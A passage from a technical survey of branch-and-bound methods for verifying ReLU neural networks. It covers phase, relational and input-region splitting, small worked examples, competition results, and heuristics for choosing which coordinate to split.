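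| MILP encoding | Phase, through a variable that is 0 or 1 | Triangle relaxation, plus the solver's own additions | Solver's rules | Solver's heuristics |
| ReluVal | Input range, chosen by gradient | Symbolic intervals | Plain enumeration | Runs on concrete inputs |
| Neurify | Phase, chosen by gradient | Linear program | Plain enumeration | Runs on concrete inputs |
| Exact star sets | Phase of every unstable ReLU | None until the last layer, then exact | Order of the neurons | Check of each final set |

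### Where the tree picture falls short

In the algorithm of the previous section, each subproblem's bound depends only on the splits that led to it. Several of the tools above are exceptions. Reluplex and Planet both analyse conflicts, meaning they work out which of their decisions caused a contradiction. Katz and colleagues give an example in which Reluplex has made eight nested splits and meets a contradiction that follows from the fifth. Reluplex can then undo splits eight, seven and six at once, without exploring their other halves, which a plain tree search would visit.

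When a learned clause comes from a single set of contradictory linear constraints, plain branch and bound would also reject the subproblems that the clause excludes. The constraints still contradict each other after more are added, so the relaxation fails in those subproblems for the same reason. Conflict analysis avoids computing a few bounds but reaches the same result. This argument does not cover clauses that a solver derives by combining several conflicts. In propositional logic, proofs that reuse derived clauses can be exponentially shorter than any tree-shaped proof, so a solver that learns such clauses may find proofs that no plain tree of similar size can match.

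Cutting planes raise a similar difficulty, because they can make the bound at one node depend on work done at others. A cutting plane is an additional linear constraint that excludes some points allowed by the relaxation but no behaviour of the real network. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 and 2026 competitions, uses cutting planes to tighten its bounds, and derives some of them from subproblems it has already finished. The verifier remains sound because valid cuts always give valid bounds, and the combination has long been known in integer programming as branch and cut. But multiplying the number of nodes by the time per node becomes a less useful estimate of total running time, because work at one node can shorten the work at another.

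Exact reachability fits the scheme poorly for a different reason. It does not use the property until the last layer, so the exact star-set method builds four sets for every c, even at c = 5.5, where interval arithmetic proves the property without splitting. The method can formally be described as branch and bound with a bound of minus infinity everywhere except at the leaves, but so can any exhaustive search.

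Actual tools rarely work this way. According to the NNV team's description in Ladner and colleagues, NNV first tests sample inputs, then tries a quick approximation, then a tighter one, and uses the exact method only if these fail. Another star-set tool, nnenum, uses several levels of abstraction to avoid splits. With such approximations, the amount of work remaining does depend on the property, although the NNV team describes them as successive attempts on the problem, not as a test on each set.

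The easiest objection to answer is that Reluplex can finish without splitting, as it did above at c = 0.9. Branch and bound can also stop at the root, either because the first relaxation proves the property or because the first input it tries is a counterexample. However, the scheme does hide some of what Reluplex does. Most of its distinctive work happens between splits, in the repairs and the tightening of limits, and the scheme labels all of this either "bounding" or "upper bound", depending on the result.

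### Methods that do not fit

Bunel and colleagues exclude all incomplete methods, as well as methods that require a twice differentiable network, handle only binary activations, or stay within a single linear region. Their claim therefore covers only complete verifiers for piecewise linear networks.

Even some of these methods fit the branch-and-bound framework badly. One family starts at a given input, computes the linear region around it and then crosses each border into the neighbouring regions. In the example, it might start at (0.5, 0), where both ReLUs are active. The region is the right-hand quarter of the square, and at c = 1.7 solving a linear program gives a minimum of 0.7 for f there. Of the quarter's two borders inside the square, crossing x1 + x2 = 0 switches off the first ReLU and leads to the bottom quarter, and crossing x1 − x2 = 0 leads to the top quarter. Both border the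 left-hand quarter. After four linear programs, no region has an unvisited neighbour and the method has proved the property.

The method does not satisfy the premise about covering. After the first step its list contains the top and bottom quarters, but the left-hand quarter is not on any list. The method establishes that it has covered the square only when it runs out of neighbours. Until then it has no lower bound for the whole problem, while a branch-and-bound verifier can report one at any time. One could fix this formally by adding a case called "everything not yet reached" with a bound of minus infinity, but this is the same trick as before and adds as little.

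### A classification that led to new tools

Both papers by Bunel's group go through the tools one at a time and identify the split, the bound and the search order in each. The unifying claim is therefore a classification rather than a theorem, and how much it covers depends on how loosely one uses these terms.

A theorem supports part of the claim. Katz and colleagues represent a run of Reluplex as a derivation tree in which every branching is a split. When Reluplex answers "unsatisfiable", each leaf ends in a contradiction between linear constraints. So a successful proof by Reluplex is a tree of phase splits with a refuted relaxation at each leaf. The same is true of Planet and of a MILP solver, as long as they do not reuse clauses or cuts. But this describes only finished proofs. Two tools may produce the same tree in very different amounts of time, because one found the right splits immediately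 and the other did much work that the tree does not record.

The classification has been useful in practice because it shows which parts of the verifiers can be swapped. Bunel and colleagues noticed that Planet keeps its pre-activation bounds unchanged after a split, and built reluBaB, which splits as Planet does but updates the bounds each time. They also noticed that neither Planet nor Reluplex splits the input region. Their tool BaBSB does, choosing the coordinate with a fast bound that Wong and Kolter had developed for robust optimisation and computing the final bound with a linear-programming solver. BaBSR applies the same idea to phase splits, which suits networks with many inputs. By the group's own measurements, the new combinations were in some cases almost a hundred times faster than the earlier tools.

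More recently, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who also develop nnenum, built a verifier called vibecheck in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. According to Ladner and colleagues, it combines bound propagation, star sets and MILP solving with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU. It came second in the 2026 competition.

### How many current tools fit

The competition's reports include teams' descriptions of their own tools, which allow a rough test of the claim that most complete verifiers are branch and bound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) contains seven descriptions, because one of the eight teams that entered withdrew. Only the descriptions of α,β-CROWN and PyRAT contain the term "branch and bound", so the claim fails by that count.

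Three of the other teams describe much the same method in different terms. CORA splits both inputs and neurons, and encloses the outputs in zonotopes, which are images of a cube under a linear map and a shift. NeuralSAT follows the design of modern SMT solvers, with learned clauses and an abstraction that detects infeasible cases. nnenum's developers describe it in terms of star sets and levels of abstraction. With these, five of the seven tools split the problem into cases and use an approximation to rule cases out. NNV would be a sixth if its staged use of approximations counts as bounding. The seventh, SobolBox, isn't a complete verifier. It samples inputs and optimises from the best ones, and its developer calls its "holds" answers high-confidence but unsound.

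In 2026 eleven teams entered thirteen tools. All seven tools from the previous year returned, and none of their teams changed whether it described its tool as branch and bound. Of the six new tools, ACT, Agate, Bright and vibecheck use the term. The other two are n2v, a Python successor to NNV, and SuperSimple, which does no splitting. In total, six of the thirteen tools use the term, or six of eleven without the two incomplete tools. Judged by what they do, nine of eleven tools use branch and bound, leaving out NNV and n2v. The sample is small and consists of teams that chose to compete, so these fractions are weak evidence about verifiers in general.

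Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. The top three in the main track, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT, broadly fit that description, and all are labelled branch and bound. But the tools in seventh, tenth and last place also have that label, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, does not. Agate came last with no points, partly because of a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

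Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple gives some idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a baseline written by Konstantin Kaulen, searches for a counterexample by gradient descent and then tries to prove the property with bound propagation on the whole input region, once with fixed bounds and once with optimised ones. In the main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 and proved 1,982. Splitting probably accounts for only part of the difference in proofs, because α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes and MILP solving and ran on a GPU, while SuperSimple ran on a machine without one.

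## Splitting on the phase of a neuron

Five of the six verifiers in the last section's table split on the phase of a ReLU. A phase split creates two subproblems from an unstable neuron with pre-activation z and output h. The active subproblem keeps the inputs with z ≥ 0 and sets h = z, and the inactive one keeps the inputs with z ≤ 0 and sets h = 0. Wang and colleagues write the inactive condition as z < 0, but a linear program can't include a strict inequality.

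A list of neurons and their phases fully describes any subproblem in the tree. Because the list contains no weights, it also applies to another network with the same architecture, though it may describe a different set of inputs there. Ugare and colleagues use this in IVAN. In their four-ReLU example, a modified network needed the same nine-node tree as the original. Starting from the leaves of the old tree reduced the number of bounds computed from nine to five, and dropping splits that had achieved little on the original network reduced it to three.

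### A straight line and a new constraint

A phase split replaces the neuron's triangle relaxation with a straight line, so this neuron no longer adds any error. Each subproblem also gains a linear constraint, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, which cuts away part of the input region.

The straight line tightens bounds only in the layers after the split neuron, because only they take h as an input. Suppose the running example had a second layer with a neuron whose pre-activation is 1 − h1. At the root, h1 lies in [0, 2], so this neuron has bounds −1 and 1 and is unstable. In the branch where the first ReLU is inactive, h1 is 0, so the second-layer pre-activation is exactly 1 and the neuron is active without being split.

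The constraint can help in every layer, because all neurons share the same inputs. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs x and y in [−1, 1] and a split that fixes x − y ≥ 0. Interval arithmetic bounds another neuron's pre-activation, x + y, from the ranges of x and y alone, so it cannot use the new constraint and gets [−2, 2]. For these two pre-activations, which are those of the running example, ignoring the constraint does not loosen the bounds. The exact range of x + y is still [−2, 2], since its extremes occur at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where x − y is zero.

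Interval arithmetic loses precision if the other neuron computes 2y − x instead. This equals y − (x − y), which is at most y and therefore at most 1. The constraint shrinks the range from [−3, 3] to [−3, 1], but interval arithmetic still gives [−3, 3].

Fixing a neuron's phase can also tighten the bounds of neurons in earlier layers. For example, if a second-layer neuron with pre-activation h1 + h2 − 1.5 is fixed as active, then h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5. The upper sides of the two triangles give h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, so x1 ≥ −0.5, and both first-layer pre-activations are at least −1.5 instead of −2. The true restriction is stronger. On the square, h1 + h2 equals x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|), so the neuron is active only where x1 is at least 0.5. The border of that region runs from (0.5, 1) to (0.75, 0.75), straight down to (0.75, −0.75), and on to (0.5, −1). A split on a first-layer neuron always cuts along a straight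 line (a hyperplane in more than two dimensions), but the cut for a deeper neuron can bend wherever an earlier neuron changes phase.

### The seven-node tree

In the running example, f = c + x1 − h1 − h2, the triangle lets each output exceed the true ReLU by up to 1 − |z|/2. This maximum error is 1 at z = 0 and falls to 0 at z = −2 and z = 2.

Splitting the first neuron removes its share of the error. The lowest output that the relaxation allows at an input (x1, x2) rises from c − 2 to c − 1 − |x1 + x2|/2. Along the cut x1 + x2 = 0 this is a gain of 1, but at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) there is no gain, because the first neuron's triangle was already exact there. All the error at those corners comes from the second neuron, whose pre-activation is zero. The bound therefore stays at c − 2 in both children, as it did for c = 1.7:

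```
root                        c - 2   at every input
|-- first active            c - 2   at (1, 1)
|   |-- second active       c - 1
|   `-- second inactive     c - 1
`-- first inactive          c - 2   at (-1, -1)
    |-- second active       c - 1
    `-- second inactive     c - 1
```

Recomputing the pre-activation bounds after the first split changes nothing, because the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where z2 reaches 2 and −2, both lie on the cut. Splitting the second neuron first gives the same tree, except that the children reach c − 2 at those two corners instead.

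For c > 2, the root bound proves the property and the tree has one node. For 1 < c ≤ 2, the tree has seven nodes regardless of the margin, because the leaves are exact.

For c ≤ 1 the property is false, and the first split helps the verifier find a counterexample. At the root every input minimises the relaxed problem, but each child has only one minimiser, (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The real output at both points is c − 1, so the search ends at the second node at the latest.

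None of this depends on the new constraints. For instance, when both ReLUs are active, f = c − x1, and its minimum is c − 1 over both the whole square and that leaf's quarter. The same is true of the other three leaves.

### When the constraint decides the result

A second small network on the same square shows what the constraint can do:

g(x1, x2) = 0.4 + ReLU(t + 0.5) − ReLU(t), where t = x1 − x2.

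The neuron with pre-activation t + 0.5 never outputs less than the neuron with pre-activation t, so the minimum of g is 0.4 and the property g > 0 holds. The triangle relaxation doesn't prove this. Since t ranges over [−2, 2], the relaxation allows the neuron with pre-activation t to output up to t/2 + 1. At t = −0.5 this is 0.75, while the other neuron's output can be 0, so the relaxed value of g can be as low as 0.4 − 0.75 = −0.35.

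Suppose the verifier splits the shifted neuron first and then, if necessary, the plain one. The lower bounds depend on how it treats the constraint:

| Subproblem | Constraint used, bounds recomputed | Constraint used, old bounds kept | Constraint ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Shifted active | 0.4 | −0.35 | −1.1 |
| Shifted inactive | 0.4 | −0.35 | −1.6 |
| Shifted active, plain active | not needed | 0.9 | 0.9 |
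| Shifted active, plain inactive | not needed | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| Shifted inactive, plain active | not needed | infeasible | −1.6 |
| Both inactive | not needed | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A verifier that recomputes the bounds finishes with three nodes. In the active child, t ≥ −0.5, so the plain neuron's bounds shrink from [−2, 2] to [−0.5, 2]. Its new triangle gives g ≥ 0.5 + t/5, which is at least 0.4. In the inactive child, t ≤ −0.5, so the plain neuron is inactive too, and g is exactly 0.4.

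With the old bounds, the tree grows to seven nodes. The linear program contains the constraint, but the plain neuron still has its wide triangle, and t = −0.5 satisfies the constraint in both children. The split neuron becomes linear without any recomputation, but every other neuron keeps its old triangle until the verifier updates its l and u.

Wang and colleagues compute the pre-activation bounds of the whole network once, at the root. After a split they update only the split neuron's bounds, because recomputing the rest at every step took too much computation on their networks. This makes the bounds looser but lets the verifier process many more nodes, and they found it better overall for most models. Their formula for a neuron's bounds also uses only splits from earlier layers, since bound propagation works backwards from that neuron to the input and never passes through other neurons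 in its layer. Both neurons of g are in the same layer, so even a full recomputation by this formula would not tighten the plain neuron's bounds.

A method that ignores the constraint gets a worse bound after the split than before it. In the active child, it replaces the shifted neuron's output with t + 0.5 over the whole square. At t = −2 this gives −1.5, which no ReLU can output and which the triangle at the root excluded. The verifier can keep the parent's bound, which is still valid for the child, but that bound is −0.35, also too low to prove the property. The order of the splits also matters. If the verifier splits the plain neuron first, both children have positive lower bounds and three nodes suffice, even without the constraint, provided the method chooses the best lower line for the shifted neuron.

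### Infeasible children

In the table, the leaf with the shifted neuron inactive and the plain neuron active requires t ≤ −0.5 and t ≥ 0. No input satisfies both, so the subproblem is infeasible and contains no counterexample. A linear-programming solver detects the contradiction, and the verifier prunes the leaf.

Without the constraints, the method cannot detect that the leaf is empty. It minimises 0.4 − t over the whole square and gets −1.6 at the input (1, −1). The real network outputs 0.9 there, so this input is not a counterexample, and no unstable neuron remains to split. In a larger network, other unstable neurons usually remain, and the verifier keeps splitting a subproblem that contains no inputs. With k unstable neurons left, this can produce up to 2ᵏ empty leaves.

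Ignoring the split constraints can also give loose bounds on feasible leaves. The leaf with the shifted neuron active and the plain neuron inactive contains inputs, and its true minimum is 0.4, but a method without the constraints gives a lower bound of −1.1. Branch and bound with such a method is therefore incomplete, even if it splits every neuron. According to Wang and colleagues, the earlier verifier Fast-and-Complete had this weakness and relied on a linear-programming solver to check for contradictory splits.

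Their own method uses optimised multipliers to restore the constraint inside bound propagation. If a subproblem is infeasible, the resulting lower bound can rise without limit, so it eventually exceeds any known upper bound. The verifier runs only a few optimisation steps per subproblem, so it can miss the infeasibility, which adds work but never causes a false proof.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the constraint by switching off the multipliers in their code. On each of seven networks, they compared the share of 200 test images for which each version proved robustness. The constraint raised the share on six networks, for example from 66 to 70.5 per cent on an MNIST network and from 33 to 41.5 per cent on a CIFAR network. On the seventh, both versions reached 46 per cent.

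### Correlated neurons

The plain neuron of g can be active only if the shifted one is, so fixing the shifted neuron as inactive also fixes the plain one as inactive. Fixing the shifted neuron as active leaves the plain neuron undecided, but its input bounds become −0.5 and 2, which reduces the largest error of its triangle relaxation from 1 to 0.4. With a shift of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the error would fall to about 0.1, and a second split would hardly be worth making.

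Correlation limits how many phase patterns can occur. If n neurons have pre-activations that differ only by a constant, as these two do, their borders are parallel and cut the region into at most n + 1 pieces, so at most n + 1 of the 2ⁿ patterns can occur. Borders in different directions allow more patterns, but still far fewer than 2ⁿ when a layer has many more neurons than the network has inputs. Ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 pieces, so ten first-layer neurons on two inputs can produce at most 56 of the 1,024 patterns. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 50 ReLUs in the first hidden layer, which allows about 2.4 million of the roughly 10¹⁵ patterns. A verifier that missed every contradiction could have to examine all 10¹⁵ in that layer alone.

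This probably helps to explain why Reluplex often had to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs in these networks.

### Splitting on the difference between two runs

Some properties compare two runs of the same network. Global robustness, for example, requires that any two inputs in a region that differ by at most ε in each coordinate produce outputs that differ by at most δ. A verifier can analyze two copies of the network together and bound the difference between their outputs. It can still split on phase, but each split fixes the phase of a neuron in only one copy.

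Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, split on the differences between two runs instead. For each neuron, their tool SABRE tracks Δz, the pre-activation in one run minus that in the other, and Δh, the corresponding difference in the neuron's output. A relational split creates one subproblem with Δz ≥ 0 and one with Δz ≤ 0.

A ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input, so Δh lies between 0 and Δz. If Δz ranges over [−1, 1], the possible pairs (Δz, Δh) fill two triangles that meet at the origin. Their convex hull is a parallelogram with twice their area, and at Δz = 0 it allows Δh to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, although the true value is 0. After a relational split, each child contains one triangle, which is already convex, so this error disappears.

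The remaining region is still a triangle, not a line. When Δz = 1, Δh can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the neuron's phase in each copy. Splitting on every difference doesn't remove this slack, so SABRE is incomplete, as Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge. Splitting on the phase of every neuron in both copies would make the relaxation exact.

On a tiny network, they find that one phase split bounds the output difference within [−0.15, 0.15] and one relational split within [−0.067, 0.15]. Global robustness limits the size of the difference, which both splits bound by 0.15. But swapping the two runs reverses the sign of every difference, so the two children of the first relational split mirror each other and a verifier could bound only one of them.

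The main experiment covers 817 problems. All the tools first ran RaVeN, a verifier that uses a single relaxation, and branched only where it failed. The table gives the number of additional problems each tool solved within the time limit. DualIS and ClasIS both split on phases, but only DualIS accounts for the differences between runs when it chooses a neuron.

| Benchmark | SABRE | DualIS | ClasIS |
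|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 67 | 9 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 54 | 27 | 23 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 27 | 8 | 6 |
| CIFAR | 23 | 31 | 28 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 33 | 23 | 24 |

Fukuda and colleagues built both phase-splitting tools themselves, because the only other branch-and-bound verifier for comparing runs, RABBit, verifies a different property. The results therefore compare kinds of split within one implementation and don't compare SABRE with an independent tool.

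On CIFAR, which tool solves more problems depends on ε. With ε = 1/256, SABRE solved 5 problems and each phase-splitting tool solved 16. With ε = 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and each phase-splitting tool solved 4. A possible reason is geometric. The error that a relational split removes grows with the range of Δz, which is small when ε is small, while the error that a phase split removes depends on the neuron's range over the whole input region. When ε is small, the two copies of a neuron are also highly correlated, so fixing the phase in one run nearly fixes it in the other.

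Fukuda and colleagues also blame the large number of unstable neurons in the CIFAR network, but another of their experiments fits that explanation poorly. As they perturbed more input coordinates, the average number of unstable ReLUs rose from 17 to 406 out of 2,068, yet SABRE's lead over the better phase-splitting tool grew from one problem (41 solved against 40) to seven (24 against 17). They suggest combining both kinds of split in one search, but have no rule yet for when to switch between them.

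## Splitting the input region

ReluVal and BaBSB divide a problem by splitting its input region rather than a neuron. Each split cuts the current range of one input coordinate at the midpoint and creates one subproblem for each half, leaving the other coordinates' ranges unchanged. If the original region is a box, every subproblem's region is also a box, which its lower and upper limits describe completely.

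A box contains the same inputs for every network, unlike a list of phases, so boxes are easy to carry over from one network to another. Ugare and colleagues reuse a tree of input splits on modified ACAS Xu networks and report that their verifier, IVAN, is 3.8 times as fast as RefineZono by geometric mean. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), a modified α,β-CROWN starts from the boxes already split during training.

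### What halving a coordinate does

Over a box, the pre-activation of a first-layer neuron with weights w has a range of width

Σ |wᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ),

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the limits of coordinate i. Halving coordinate i therefore narrows the range of every neuron that gives it a non-zero weight. In the running example, halving x1 reduces both widths from 4 to 3. Narrower ranges give smaller triangles, smaller triangles give narrower ranges in the next layer, and so on to the output.

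Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, point out that the triangle relaxation allows no output on either half that it doesn't allow on the whole box, so neither half can have a lower bound below its parent's. Some fast methods lack this guarantee because they keep only one lower side of each triangle, for instance h ≥ z if u > −l and h ≥ 0 otherwise. For ReLU(x) on [−1.1, 1], this rule gives a lower bound of 0. On the right half, [−0.05, 1], it switches to the other side and gives −0.05. The verifier can still use the parent's bound of 0 for this half.

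Splitting the input region once can fix the phases of several ReLUs. The network g of the last section has two ReLUs with pre-activations t + 0.5 and t, where t = x1 − x2. On the box where x1 lies in [0, 1] and x2 in [−1, 1], t ranges over [−1, 2] and both neurons are unstable. If the box is split at x2 = 0, t is never negative in the lower half, so both neurons are active there. Any number of further neurons with pre-activations t + b, where b ≥ 0, would also be active there. In the upper half, the range of t narrows only to [−1, 1], so both neurons remain unstable.

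Neither half of a box is ever empty, so the verifier has no contradictory splits to detect. The limits of the box also enter every bound directly. If bound propagation finds a linear function with f(x) ≥ a·x + b on the box, its minimum is

a⁺·l + a⁻·u + b,

where a⁺ keeps the positive entries of a and a⁻ the negative ones. This needs no linear program, and no multipliers to restore a lost constraint.

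These advantages apply to splitting the input variables of a box-shaped region. If the region also has slanted sides, half of the box around it may contain no permitted input. *Closing the Loop*, which verifies a neural controller together with the system it controls, also splits the system's state at later time steps. The range of that state comes from a relaxation, so one half may contain no reachable state.

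Input splitting doesn't depend on ReLUs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use it to prove inequalities that combine a neural controller, the equations of a physical system and a Lyapunov function, whose steady decrease shows that the system is stable. The method needs only a linear lower and upper bound for each operation, and these bounds get closer as the box shrinks, at a rate that depends on the function. Over a pre-activation range of width w, the upper side of a ReLU's triangle is at most w/4 too high, so halving the range halves that limit. For a smooth function such as the sine, the error of a straight line through the end points is at most w²/8, so halving the range divides the limit by four.

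### Three nodes and fifty-five

In the running example f = c + x1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), splitting the input region at x1 = 0 raises the bound from c − 2 to c − 5/3. At c = 1.7 this completes the proof with three nodes, even though neither ReLU is stable in either half.

At c = 1.1 the property still holds, with a margin of 0.1. Suppose the verifier halves x1 first and then alternates between the coordinates:

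| Level | Boxes | Size of each | Lowest bound | Boxes left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 × 2 | −0.900 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 × 2 | −0.567 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 × 1 | −0.400 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.5 × 1 | −0.233 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.5 × 0.5 | −0.150 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.25 × 0.5 | −0.067 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.25 × 0.25 | −0.025 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.125 × 0.25 | 0.017 | 0 |

The tree has 55 nodes. From level 4 on, only the boxes at the four corners of the square stay open. Consider the square cell of side s at the corner (1, 1), with s at most 1. The first ReLU is active there, and the pre-activation of the second ranges over [−s, s], so the upper side of its triangle is h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + s)/2. Hence

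f ≥ c + x1 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + s)/2 = c − (x1 + x2)/2 − s/2 ≥ c − 1 − s/2.

The same calculation gives the same bound at the other corners. At c = 1.1 the cell stays open until s falls below 0.2.

A box stays open only if the relaxation is loose on it and f is small on it. The relaxation is loose where a neuron remains unstable, which happens on boxes that a diagonal of the square passes through. f is small only near the edge of the square. A cell on the edge but off the diagonals has no unstable neuron, so its bound is exact and at least 0.1. The next cell inwards along the diagonal has an unstable neuron, but f is higher by s there, and the cell's bound is c − 1 + s/2. The diagonals meet the edge only at the corners, so only the corner boxes can stay open.

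The input-split tree grows slowly as the margin shrinks, from 31 nodes at c = 1.2 to 55 at c = 1.1 and 79 at c = 1.05. Each further halving of the margin adds another 24 nodes. The phase-split tree has seven nodes in all these cases. At c = 1 the corner bound is −s/2, which never becomes positive, so termination becomes a problem.

### The cost of many dimensions

The 55-node tree has 28 leaves. A uniform grid of its smallest boxes would have 128, so cutting only the open boxes saves most of the work. Dividing each of d coordinates into k parts gives kᵈ boxes, which grows quickly with d. Dividing each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, which a verifier can handle, but dividing each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image into two parts gives about 10²³⁶. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls input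 splitting intractable for image classification for this reason.

With some methods, even the first split takes work exponential in the input dimension d. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes a strategy that halves the cell along every coordinate at once, creating 2ᵈ cells per split. It also describes an alternative that splits only some coordinates, but selects them by running the network at the cell's 2ᵈ corners.

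Cutting one coordinate at a time only spreads the growth in the number of boxes over more levels. Halving every side of a box takes d levels and produces 2ᵈ boxes if the verifier prunes nothing. Levels 0 to 3 of the table show this for two inputs. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, but a batch of 65,536 boxes is only enough to halve each of 16 coordinates once.

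Larger cells reduce the number of problems but make each one harder, so the best size depends on the verifier. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) first runs a complete verifier on the whole region and splits it in half only if the verifier runs out of time. The verifier can reuse the conflicts it has already learned when it solves each half, because a combination of phases that is contradictory on a box is also contradictory on any part of it.

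The size of the branch-and-bound tree grows exponentially only in the number of input coordinates that need splitting. If nearly all of a network's relaxation error comes from three of its hundreds of inputs, splitting on those three keeps the tree small.

### Width and gradient

A small network on the usual square separates the rules for choosing a coordinate:

q(x1, x2) = 10.1 + 10·x1 + ReLU(x2 + 0.5) − ReLU(x2).

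The minimum of q is 0.1, so the property q > 0 holds. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.15, and all of its error comes from the two ReLUs, which depend only on x2. Splitting the range of x2 in half gives exact lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.6 on the two halves, which completes the proof with three nodes. Splitting the range of x1 in half instead leaves the bound at −0.15 in the left half.

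The simplest rule cuts the longest edge, the coordinate with the largest uᵢ − lᵢ. Bunel and colleagues use it in their basic input-splitting method. It only has to compare d numbers, and repeated cuts eventually narrow every coordinate. On q, the two edges have equal length. However, the rule ignores the network and depends on the units of the inputs. One ACAS Xu property covers distances from 0 to 60,760, two angles with a range of 2π, and speeds with ranges of 1,100 and 1,200. In these units, the rule would make 30 cuts to the distance and speeds along every branch before cutting an angle. It therefore makes sense only after the inputs are put on a common scale.

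ReluVal, from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), takes the network into account by multiplying the width by a bound on the gradient:

sᵢ = Uᵢ(uᵢ − lᵢ), where |∂f/∂xᵢ| ≤ Uᵢ on the whole box.

The gradient of a ReLU network is a product of its weight matrices in which each ReLU contributes a factor of 1 if it is active, 0 if it is inactive, and the interval [0, 1] if it is unstable. Multiplying backwards from the output with interval arithmetic gives the bounds Uᵢ for all coordinates in one pass, so the work per decision grows only with the size of the first weight matrix.

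In the running example, the slope of f is 1 − a1 − a2 along x1 and a2 − a1 along x2, where a1 and a2 are the two factors. While both neurons are unstable, both slopes lie in [−1, 1], so both bounds are 1 and the rule cuts the longer edge. After the first cut along x1, the rule chooses x2, as in the table.

The rule chooses poorly on q. The bounds are 10 for x1 and 1 for x2, so the scores are 20 and 2. In the left half, x1 still scores 10, and the rule keeps cutting x1 until its score falls from 2.5 to 1.25, below the score of x2. That takes four cuts, and the finished tree has 11 nodes instead of three. A steep slope makes the output vary, but the relaxation reproduces a linear slope exactly, so a cut along it gains nothing. Rubies-Royo and colleagues also object that the bound Uᵢ may be far above any slope that occurs, and that even a slope that does occur may occur only in a tiny part of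 the box.

A faster variant ranks coordinates by the size of their coefficients in the linear relaxation. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) lists it among existing heuristics. It takes almost no extra computation when the verifier has already computed the coefficients. But at the root of the running example, the linear lower bound is the constant c − 2, so both coefficients are zero, even though cutting either coordinate raises the bound by a third.

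### Trying every cut

BaBSB tests the cuts instead of guessing. For each coordinate i, it forms the two halves, estimates a lower bound for each, Lᵢ₀ and Lᵢ₁, and picks

i* = arg maxᵢ min(Lᵢ₀, Lᵢ₁).

The minimum of the two halves' lower bounds is the natural score for a cut because the weaker half determines the parent's lower bound afterward. Bunel and colleagues mention the maximum and the product as alternatives.

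The estimates come from Wong and Kolter's fast bound, which replaces each unstable ReLU with a strip between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). On q, the estimates are −0.275 for a cut along x1 and −0.15 for a cut along x2, so the rule picks x2. Both are negative, so neither proves the property, but the rule uses them only to rank the coordinates. The final bounds on the halves from the x2 cut are positive.

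Each decision requires 2d estimates for d inputs, or 10 for ACAS Xu and 1,568 for an MNIST image, and the verifier uses only one pair of halves. Each estimate also takes longer when the first layer has more inputs. Bunel and colleagues describe the computation as growing at least linearly with the input dimension and give this as one reason the method fails on image networks. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* applies the same idea during training. It computes the total loss on both halves for every coordinate and makes the cut with the lowest total.

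### Shadow prices

Rubies-Royo and colleagues estimate the effect of every cut without trying any. They compute each pre-activation bound with a linear program, and along with the optimum the solver returns a shadow price for every constraint, the rate at which the optimum changes as that constraint moves. Halving a box amounts to moving one of its faces to the middle. If moving face i changes its limit by Δ, the new bounds of a neuron are roughly

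l′ ≈ l + (dl/dbᵢ)Δ and u′ ≈ u + (du/dbᵢ)Δ,

where bᵢ is the position of the face. In the first layer the rates are the shadow prices themselves, up to sign. In deeper layers the triangles also change with the box, so the rates there depend on those of all earlier layers, and the method computes them layer by layer.

It then cuts the coordinate with the smallest value of

L(i) = −Σ max(0, u′)·min(0, l′),

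where the sum runs over all neurons. A neuron that becomes stable contributes zero, and one with a bound near zero contributes little. On q the sum is 1.75 before any cut. Moving a face of x1 leaves it at 1.75, while moving a face of x2 reduces it to 0.25 or 0, depending on the face, so the rule picks x2.

Solving the linear programs yields the shadow prices with no extra computation, but each box needs up to two programs per neuron, or about 600 for an ACAS Xu network. The verifier must also store a rate for each combination of bound and box face. A box has 2d faces, so this table is small for five inputs and large for an image.

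On ACAS Xu, with three hours per network, the rule usually needed fewer nodes than the gradient rule:

| Property | Gradient rule | Shadow prices | Time relative to gradient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,241 | 4,541 | 0.873 |
| 3 | 464 | 164 | 0.361 |
| 4 | 84 | 82 | 0.922 |
| 6 | over 1,808 (timeout) | 1,210 | below 0.682 |
| 8 | 95 | 245 | 1.215 |
| 9 | 947 | 737 | 0.791 |

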